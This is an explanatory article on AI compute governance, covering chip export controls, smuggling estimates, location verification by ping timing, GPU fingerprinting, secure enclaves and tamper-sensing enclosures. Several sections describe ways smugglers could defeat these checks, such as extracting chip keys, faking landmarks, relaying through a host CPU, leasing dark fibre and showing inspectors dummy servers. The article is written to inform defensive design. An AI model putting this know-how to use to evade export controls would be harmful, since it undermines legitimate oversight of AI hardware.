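# Hardware and Chip-Security Engineers in AI Compute Governance

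## What compute governance is and why it needs chip engineers

Compute governance means steering the development and use of AI through rules on who may have AI chips and what they may do with them. "Compute" means processing power, and AI chips are processors specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. Some of the rules are ordinary trade law, like a ban on selling a chip to certain countries. Others would work through the chip itself, which would report its location, prove what software it runs, or stop working without a valid licence. These features need engineers to design them and other engineers to try to break them, but few people with those skills work at the think tanks, non-profits and agencies that want the features.

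### Why chips are a point of control

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *AI hardware*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives four reasons to expect rules about chips to work: AI developers cannot do without them, they can be counted, they are physical, and their supply chain is concentrated.

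A company needs thousands of specialised chips running for months to train a leading model, which general-purpose processors cannot do. Each chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a company using older chips pays more and waits longer. The chips have to sit close together because they exchange data constantly during training, so a large training run needs a large building with a large electricity supply. Few firms can make such chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits, and each machine is the size of a living room and costs about $150 million.

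Chips, unlike algorithms, can be counted, and analysts do so from the outside. Their usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide.

Control over chips weakens with time, though. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that chips and algorithms both improve, so any given dangerous capability needs less hardware every year. A government that wants to keep that capability out of reach has to keep widening its controls, and each expansion affects more harmless buyers.

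### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and has tightened them several times. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China.

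Enforcement has relied mostly on paperwork, tips, intelligence and occasional inspections. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told Emily Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that two features of the trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the chips but have them manufactured abroad, where American police can't easily reach them. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at every sale. In one case CNAS described, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

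*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the total. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median in physical chips is about 466,000. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, then scaled up the sum on the guess that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two results are fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade.

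The evidence is still thin. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. One is a US indictment accusing Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could catalogue about 86,000 at the company's sites. No court has established that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Customs records offer some independent support. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

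The Megaspeed case also shows that a seller and a regulator can both know how many chips a customer bought and still not know where 50,000 of them are.

### Building a rule into the hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature in or around a chip that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's location or use. iPhones, for example, install only applications that Apple has approved. CNAS traced this restriction to the Secure Enclave, a module that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the phone. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device. All other software loads after it, so whoever controls the firmware controls the rest. Apple signs its code with a secret cryptographic key, and the phone checks the signature as it starts up and doesn't run code with a bad signature. Even with the phone in hand, the owner cannot bypass this check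 without finding a flaw in the design.

Apple's module is an example of a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. An enclave can keep a secret key, which makes attestation possible. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and an outsider can check that statement remotely. Google uses this kind of method to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a similar device in the player's computer to catch cheats.

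Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, including in-person inspection. Most researchers are interested in remote methods, in which trusted servers send the chip a signal and time the reply. The delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Attestation is then needed to show that the reply came from that chip and not from another device near the server.

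CNAS described two further mechanisms that would go beyond checking. With offline licensing, each licence would allow a chip a limited number of operations, after which the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new one. A bandwidth limit would let a chip communicate at high speed with only a set number of others, so that a buyer could run ordinary workloads but could not join thousands of chips together to train a frontier model. FlexHEG, a more ambitious proposal, would seal an AI chip and a rule-enforcing processor inside one tamper-resistant casing.

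In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials. CNAS cited it as the kind of HEM to avoid. Critics of chip tracking can cite it as a precedent, so a designer who wants customers abroad to accept a mechanism has to show that it contains no similar back door.

The comparison with phones also makes securing chips look easier than it is. Most iPhone owners are content with Apple's lock, which protects them from thieves. A smuggler who has paid a premium for a rack of GPUs wants to remove the lock, may have a state laboratory's help, and can work on the hardware in private for months. Companies rarely design commercial security features with such an attacker in mind. CNAS concluded that existing features would need substantial hardening before governments could rely on them against well-resourced attackers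 with physical access.

### From proposal to adoption

Abbey Chaver, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes three stages in bringing an idea of this sort into use. First, a policy research institute identifies an objective and proposes a way to meet it. A technical team then builds a working version and attacks it to find weaknesses. Finally, a chipmaker puts it in a product, an industry body writes it into a standard, or a government requires it by law.

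Location verification has gone furthest along this path. By Chaver's account, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was the first to promote it publicly. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that signal-timing software, which requires no change to the silicon, looked feasible and fairly cheap to put on chips in the near future. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, reports working prototypes on Nvidia H100s. These prototypes don't show whether the check would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

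Adoption has begun, with NVIDIA setting the terms. In 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The software is free and open source, and it uses cryptography to verify the integrity of each GPU (Dylan Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, perhaps one per cent of the world's stock.

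Each stage needs different people. In Chaver's assessment, the policy institutes need staff with both a strong security background and policy skills. The building stage needs security engineers who know AI systems from the chip upwards, and attackers as skilled as those a hostile state could employ. Adoption needs people who can write standards and persuade companies and officials to use them. Chaver found that the policy institutes were the most mature part of the field. Outside the AI companies, few organisations could do the building, and for many proposals there were none.

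### What an analyst can settle and what takes an engineer

Much of compute governance doesn't need engineers. Epoch AI built its smuggling estimate from court papers, journalism and statistics. Policy analysts can decide what a rule is for, which countries it should cover and who should answer for a missing chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends, for example, that regulators at first let companies choose their own method of location verification, that one body be responsible for knowing where every chip ought to be, and that a certified third party run the verification servers. These recommendations concern incentives and conflicts of interest, which lawyers and economists are well equipped to assess.

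Outsiders are badly placed to judge whether a mechanism is feasible, as the argument over the Chip Security Act shows. This bill in Congress would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's own people saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster was unusually well equipped to question the industry's claims because he is a former particle physicist who, as Reuters noted in 2025, has designed computer chips himself. Most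 legislators and their staff would have had to choose which expert to believe. Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes it difficult to argue that tracking is simply infeasible. However, a tool for customers who want to prove where their chips are is much easier to build than one that a smuggler cannot fool.

Analysts can help estimate what location verification would cost. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare ways of locating chips, and concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But a simulation depends on inputs such as how many servers the system requires or how often an honest customer fails a check, and good values for these come from people who have built and run something similar.

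Non-specialists are least able to judge whether a governance mechanism will resist attack. A design that looks sound on paper can be broken in a few weeks by someone with a probe, and the only persuasive evidence is that capable people tried to break it and failed. Judging whether a mechanism could work on existing chips also takes inside knowledge. CNAS observed that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already contain many of the features a mechanism would need. If those features suffice, an update could add the mechanism to chips already in data centres. Otherwise, it has to wait for a new generation of chips and will not cover any sold before then.

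The people who answer these questions are loosely called "hardware engineers," but they come from at least five professions, and a single location check would draw on all of them.

A chip designer decides which circuits go onto the silicon, including the one that holds the chip's secret key. Mistakes here are the most serious, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. A firmware engineer writes the code that starts the chip and answers the server's signal, and has to stop the owner from replacing that code with an older version that contains a known flaw. An applied cryptographer designs the exchange between chip and server so that nobody can forge a reply or replay an old one. A data-centre network engineer knows how firewalls and indirect cable routes delay a signal, and how to reach a chip whose operator keeps it off the public internet. A hardware-security tester then attacks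 the result, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, or by working out the key from tiny changes in power consumption.

Some people can do two of these jobs, but hardly anyone can do all five. The 80,000 Hours list of useful backgrounds also includes semiconductor manufacturing, cloud computing and distributed computing, and its guide warns that the expertise most in demand takes years of study or work with hardware. A think tank that hires one excellent chip designer can get a reliable answer about what would fit on next-generation chips, but may still have nobody who can judge whether an adversary with a laboratory could extract the key within a month.

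## Verifying where a chip is: how it works and who can build it

The arithmetic behind a location check fits on one line. Most of the engineering deals with two problems. Signals travel less directly over the internet than the arithmetic assumes, and the server has to verify that a reply came from the right chip.

### The timing bound

Ping-based location verification starts with a trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't replay an earlier reply.

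The time for the whole exchange is the round-trip time, or RTT. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if d is the chip's distance from the landmark and v is the signal's speed,

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 ms. The chip is then at most 200 km/ms × 4 ms / 2 = 400 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but it can't be in China. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the signal would need about 13 ms each way through fibre, so no reply could arrive that way in under about 26 ms.

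Each millisecond of RTT adds 100 km to the bound, including time the chip spends computing its signature. A designer therefore wants signing to be fast and to always take the same amount of time.

Real connections are slower than bare fibre. In the 2024 proposal that brought the idea to policymakers, IAPS used measured signal times between Asian cities as examples. A signal from Tokyo to a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, giving a bound of 933 km. The cities are only about 400 km apart, but the bound is still tight enough to exclude China. It doesn't exclude North Korea, but IAPS did so on the grounds that the country's internet connections are too poor for such a fast reply. A signal from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 ms, giving a bound of 4,848 km. A circle that size contains both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the measurement can't establish whether the chip is in China. IAPS would treat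 the failure to rule out China as a reason to investigate.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because honest customers get slow replies too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence" for this reason. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

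Engineers have a few ways to deal with network delays. An unsigned technical outline, which builds on the IAPS proposal and draws on interviews with seven professors, proposes that each landmark ping the chip about 20 times and keep the shortest time, since congestion can only add delay. The system would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Landmarks would also ping one another across known distances to measure how far a signal travels in a given time on the local network. With this sort of calibration, researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450.

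A landmark's usefulness for catching smugglers depends mostly on its location. The upper limit it measures on an honest chip's distance must be smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden country. IAPS thought a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, Africa and Western Europe, while parts of East Asia might need one for every large city.

### How an owner can interfere with the timing

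A chip's owner usually controls the network around it and can delay a reply or route it indirectly. Both lengthen the measured time and widen the circle in which the chip could be. Neither can make a reply arrive sooner than the signal could have travelled, so they can't make the chip look closer than it is. If a chip passes only when it answers within, say, 4 ms, a smuggler gains nothing by slowing the answer.

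Delay does more harm to a system that locates a chip by combining several landmarks, because an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. In one published experiment that IAPS cites, such an attack moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This is a concern for a regulator who wants to search for missing chips, but one who only wants proof that a chip is still near Singapore can mostly ignore it.

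Speeding a signal up is harder, though not always impossible. A smuggler can avoid the routers and congestion of the public internet by leasing dark fibre, which is cable that a network company has laid but isn't using. IAPS estimated the rent at $7,800 to $117,000 a month for the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland. The signal still can't travel faster than 200 km per millisecond, but it can arrive sooner than a calibrated estimate predicts, because calibration assumes the usual delays. Systems that rely more on calibration for precision are therefore more vulnerable to an attacker with a private line.

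Radio and lasers travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than light travels in fibre. A cautious designer could use that figure in the formula. The chip in Shenzhen would still fail, because it would need more than 17 ms to respond to Singapore. But the chip that really is in Tokyo could wrongly fail too, because its circle around Osaka would grow to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. After trying the stricter rule on real ping times, IAPS guessed that it might wrongly fail chips whose reported location is true more than half the time.

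Attackers can also target the servers. IAPS cites work in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. If the chip does the timing itself, perhaps because it is designed to shut down in the wrong country, the owner can set up fake landmarks nearby. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus described this attack in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Inside a private data centre, someone can impersonate as many Google servers as they like, and the chip will calculate that it is 5 ms from one. He proposes that the chip also authenticate the servers, which requires a security processor that can run its own network connection.

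### Why the check depends on the key

Suppose the smuggler leaves a small computer in Singapore and takes the GPU to Shenzhen. The small computer receives the challenge almost immediately. If it doesn't have the GPU's key, it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 26 ms. If it has a copy of the key, it can sign the challenge itself, and the landmark will record a GPU in Singapore. Better network measurement would not expose this, because the timing is already accurate and only the identity of the signing device is false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore names protection of the private key as the main security issue in any such scheme.

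James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia keeps its key on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, where it is tiny and difficult to remove. But laboratories do have tools for copying it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) mentions focused ion beams, which can cut into a circuit, and laser scanning microscopes. The paper also notes that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system, the security features that hold the key, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

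Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler who has a laboratory extract one frees only that chip from location verification, and only if the chip still works afterward. Repeating this for 10,000 GPUs would be a serious industrial project. Location verification could tolerate a few of these expensive extractions, but not a flaw that let attackers read keys out through software, because the same program would work on every chip of that model.

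The CPU, the general-purpose processor in the same server as the GPU, is a second weak point because most AI chips rely on it to communicate over a network. The outline would let the CPU relay only messages that the GPU has signed, and it warns that the CPU must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them from far away. Even if the GPU's key is secure, a careless design could let the GPU prove its identity once and the CPU then answer the timed pings, so that the landmark measures the distance to the CPU instead of the GPU. Newer products that put the two processors in one unit reduce the problem, because the owner can't easily separate them.

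### Who can do each part of the work

The job divides fairly cleanly by profession, and less evenly by who has the access to do it.

| Task | Skill | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Place and calibrate landmarks, interpret the times | Network measurement | Universities, cloud companies, network-security firms |
| Design the challenge and reply so that nobody can forge them | Applied cryptography | Outsiders can design it, but the chipmaker has to adopt it |
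| Put a unique key in every chip and protect it | Silicon design and manufacturing | Only the chipmaker and its manufacturers |
| Make the chip sign challenges quickly | Firmware | Only the chipmaker |
| Let challenges through the firewall | Data-centre networking | The chip's owner |
| Try to steal the key or cheat the clock | Hardware-security testing | Outsiders, though the chipmaker's documents help a great deal |

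Chipmakers put the cryptographic key into the silicon at the factory. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that his company installs one, which later lets a customer confirm where a chip came from. In 2020 he also looked into embedding location tracking, with final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor. This would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon decided against it. An AI chip sells for thousands of times as much. Nvidia's current models already have keys, so the remaining work is mostly firmware.

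That work looks modest. Petrie, drawing on his time at Intel, didn't think it would be "that much work" for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put firmware development at under $1 million, and an earlier IAPS estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggested that a systematic rollout might take as little as six months. Transformer also reported the objection that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. Both timelines can be right, because a firmware update can use a key already on the chip, but if attackers learn to extract that key, moving it somewhere safer would require changing the hardware.

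The job is small, but it requires access that outsiders don't have. Nvidia's GPUs, like Apple's phones, are built to run firmware that their maker has signed. Even a think tank with ten excellent firmware engineers couldn't put a location check on customers' chips unless Nvidia agreed to release it. The engineers could write a specification, a demonstration that runs on the host server, or a well-informed reply to a company that says a location check can't be done.

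More kinds of organizations could run the landmarks. A university or a cloud company could technically do it as well as a chipmaker, but Avellar and Grunewald assign this job to the chipmaker too, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That matches 100 to 500 servers at the $25,000 each that Transformer reported. IAPS originally guessed several dozen servers at a few thousand dollars each, though the difference is small beside the industry's profits. CSET prefers a certified third party so that the company that sold the chips isn't the one vouching for where they are.

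### What people have built so far

The 2024 proposal contained very little hardware engineering. It compared three families of methods for locating a chip: having the chip report its own position, for example from GPS; working out the position from the networks and radio signals around it; and timing the chip's replies to a server. It favored timing because the other two were so easy to fake. Researchers had spoofed GPS with about $200 of equipment. The proposal described the cryptography only in broad terms and left the protocols and the handling of keys to later work. The two policy researchers who wrote it could identify a promising method and estimate its cost from public data, but going much further would have required a security engineer.

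According to Transformer, someone has since built a prototype that demonstrates the method on Nvidia H100s, with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the second. This suggests that a landmark network doesn't need dedicated buildings or machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", but it shows that a GPU's existing security features can take part in a timed exchange. However, an H100 sits in a host server with a separate CPU, so the result depends on the host working as intended, and a smuggler would control the host.

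In December 2025, a Reuters story, reprinted as *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location-verification software. The software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip, and an official expected it to do so about as well as other internet-based services. Nvidia's public announcement instead emphasised that the optional service would help data-centre operators watch for overheating, faults and wasted power. The software could read data from a GPU but not change its settings, and the company stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

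The product reached general release in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, the tool that foreign neoclouds now have to use. A program on the customer's server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on the device. NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with reference values from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The service attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but only monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Attestation therefore leaves out many valuable GPUs, including the H100s that Transformer described vendors selling openly in Shenzhen.

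Attestation of this kind shows that a genuine GPU with unmodified firmware signed a report. To learn where the GPU was, someone also has to time the signature. If the program on the host answers the timed signal while the GPU signs a separate report, a dishonest operator could keep the host in Malaysia and the GPU elsewhere. Before relying on the software against smugglers, a regulator would want an outside engineer to determine which component answers the timed signal.

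### Identifying a chip without a key

If the stored key is the weak point, tiny manufacturing differences between processors of the same model might identify the chip instead. Tee and Happel measured these differences with software alone. Their program makes a GPU's many processing blocks race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

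If a chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could record it and send the recording, so the program produces a different fingerprint for each seed it is given. The seed is a number that determines which part of each block joins the race and how long it waits first. Before a chip goes on sale, its registrar would run the program on many seeds and store the results. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each seed only once, and check both the fingerprint and how long the reply took.

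The test used 24 Nvidia H200s from an online rental market, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs. Tee and Happel registered eight of every ten runs and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. Matching a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. That is impressive for a program written without Nvidia's help, but the test can't exclude an error rate of 1.5%, which would produce 1,500 wrong answers in a fleet of 100,000. Larger fleets also contain more chips that happen to resemble each other. Tee and Happel don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives shipping, a power cut or a hot summer.

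Timing is a bigger difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to work out the distance. If an owner finds a way to run the program 1% faster, the saving is 29 ms, more than the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel raise this danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to do it. A signature from a stored key has this problem much less. Fingerprinting, at least in its present form, protects the chip's identity but makes the timing less reliable.

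Registration would also take some factory time. Checking a chip every week for five years uses 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, each chip would need about an hour and forty minutes of computing before it ships, and Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* took a similar approach a month later, in June 2026, using a map of the delays inside each GPU as a fingerprint. With 167 public landmarks, the system placed an older Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a newer B200 to within 44 km. These results apply to cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative one can slow its replies or stop answering.

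The two projects suggest that outsiders can invent a verification method but will struggle to prove it secure. A pair of researchers with rented GPUs produced a working fingerprint, but only by trial and error, because the chip's inner workings are proprietary. They couldn't show that an attacker without the chip is unable to simulate its fingerprint. Showing that would take several rounds of attack and repair, and they say inside knowledge of GPUs would help greatly.

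### Pings compared with inspections

An inspector can check a chip's location by going to look, without relying on the chip itself. In a September 2026 study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET compared five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which covers GPS, network mapping and pings. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

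CSET then compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, in the simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is a stronger result than an average in favour of pings, because no combination of assumptions in the model reversed the ranking. But the model can't show how often a determined smuggler would defeat a system that nobody has yet seriously attacked.

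Avellar and Grunewald, however, rate mail-in inspections as highly effective. The regulator would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip that was supposed to be in Singapore but had been smuggled to Shenzhen would have trouble getting back in time. Data centres already replace failed GPUs, about nine in every 2,000 each year at one American supercomputing centre, so the burden on owners would be small. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake, but nobody would have to write firmware, which makes the method attractive to a government without chip engineers.

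Satellite positioning might also improve. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. The owner would have to install an antenna because satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre. In the outline that followed the IAPS proposal, this option is mainly for sites near a restricted border, where timing alone is too imprecise.

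Inspections and pings can fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who made a few of the machines power up and attest would have caught the deception, because dummy servers can't sign a challenge. A ping can't show why a chip replied too slowly or not at all. The cause may be smuggling, a firewall or a broken cable, and somebody has to go and find out. CSET therefore recommends using inspections to follow up leads from pings.

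CSET also judged that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that get too little attention in the debate. It expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". A ping-based check, however strong its cryptography, can't find Chinese companies that rent chips legally installed in a permitted country. It also can't locate a chip in a crate, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, because the chip has to be running and connected to respond.

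That last gap is large, since investigators have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A chip that goes missing between the factory and the data centre never responds to a first ping, and a landmark cannot detect that a chip is missing if it has never had contact with it. Someone has to keep a register of every chip sold, with the site where it should be and the date by which it should report. BIS could require such a register without hiring any hardware engineers, but it would depend on sellers and resellers to report each sale.

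## Secure enclaves and tamper-resistant enclosures: how they work and who can build them

A ping can show that a chip is in Singapore, but an outsider needs evidence from inside the machine to tell whether the chip is running a chatbot or training a model that some rule forbids. AI chips can already produce some of this evidence because their makers sell that ability as a security feature. Nvidia introduced its version, confidential computing, with the H100 so that a company renting a GPU could hide its data from the cloud firm that owns the machine.

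### How a chip proves what it runs

Nvidia has published only outlines of the system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its design by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. The eight researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, still couldn't tell which of two security processors handles some of the tasks.

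At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses on each GPU's silicon. Nobody can change the key, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

When the GPU powers up, it goes through secure boot, a kind of signature check also used in iPhones. A short program fixed in the silicon checks the first piece of firmware before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on until the GPU is ready for work.

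Secure boot keeps out unsigned code, but an outsider also needs to know which signed code is running, since an old version may contain a known flaw. The GPU therefore measures its software by computing a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the component changes. The H100 signs a report containing up to 64 of these measurements. It derives the signing key from both the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so a GPU that starts up with different firmware has a different signing key.

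The outsider's software then checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the machine's owner has planted a false one. It also queries Nvidia's servers to see whether the company has revoked any of them. If the signature on the report is valid, the software compares the GPU's hashes with Nvidia's reference values, as Fleet Intelligence does. The GPU fails if even one hash doesn't match.

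Every step depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the correct hashes. An American regulator might accept this, but China's government presumably wouldn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the main obstacles to verification between the United States and China.

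### What a pass leaves open

Passing the check shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware signed the report, but not which model the GPU is training. The training program starts out in the memory of the server's CPU, so the CPU needs its own enclave and signed report, which some Intel and AMD processors provide. The two reports describe only the software present at the start, so someone has to record the code and data loaded later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on signing such records with keys held in the hardware.

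These tools are already useful when the owner cooperates. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used enclaves in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

Scale has been a second limitation. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because confidential computing on their machine didn't support more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between the GPUs in one system. But a frontier training run involves thousands of GPUs across many servers, and an outsider would need a single proof covering all of them.

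The owner can also leave the feature off, so a developer could produce perfect records for its permitted work and run the forbidden job without keeping any. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest firmware that records every job and a form of secure boot that the owner can't disable. An inspector could then ask for records covering all the hours the chips were running.

Physical access is the hardest problem. Nvidia's security model covers an attacker who replaces firmware or moves the GPU to another machine, but not one who opens the chip's package and probes the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues point out that such attacks are difficult and often destroy the silicon. That protects a cloud customer well enough against a dishonest technician, but it is a much weaker defence against a government that owns 10,000 GPUs and can ruin a hundred of them while its engineers learn.

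Researchers have also repeatedly broken commercial enclaves from leading companies, sometimes on small budgets. One hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device dedicated to guarding keys) they had obtained. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and start-up protections, though that count partly reflects how hard people looked. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with an update, but flaws in the silicon can require replacing the chips. On Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Some products have become much more secure. Breaking into an up-to-date iPhone, for example, is far harder than it was ten years ago.

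### A case that senses intrusion

The usual protection against physical attack is a sealed case with sensors in its walls. Companies have used such cases for decades around the small processors that protect cryptographic keys, for example in banking. A fine conductor winds back and forth through the wall, and a circuit inside constantly measures its capacitance or resistance. A cut or a hole changes the reading, and the circuit erases the keys, ideally within milliseconds. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery keeps the sensors and the circuit running while the chip is unplugged.

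One variant needs no battery. The chip works out its key from the electrical properties of the case each time it starts, so a damaged case yields the wrong key. However, measuring these properties can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would still add active sensors.

A chip without its keys can't sign reports and will fail its next check, which is enough if a regulator can then send someone to ask what happened. If the owner no longer cares about inspections and just wants a working GPU, the enclosure also has to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that a manufacturer could add to existing boards to burn out critical circuits, and one-time electrical switches spread through the silicon, which would have to be part of the chip's design from the start.

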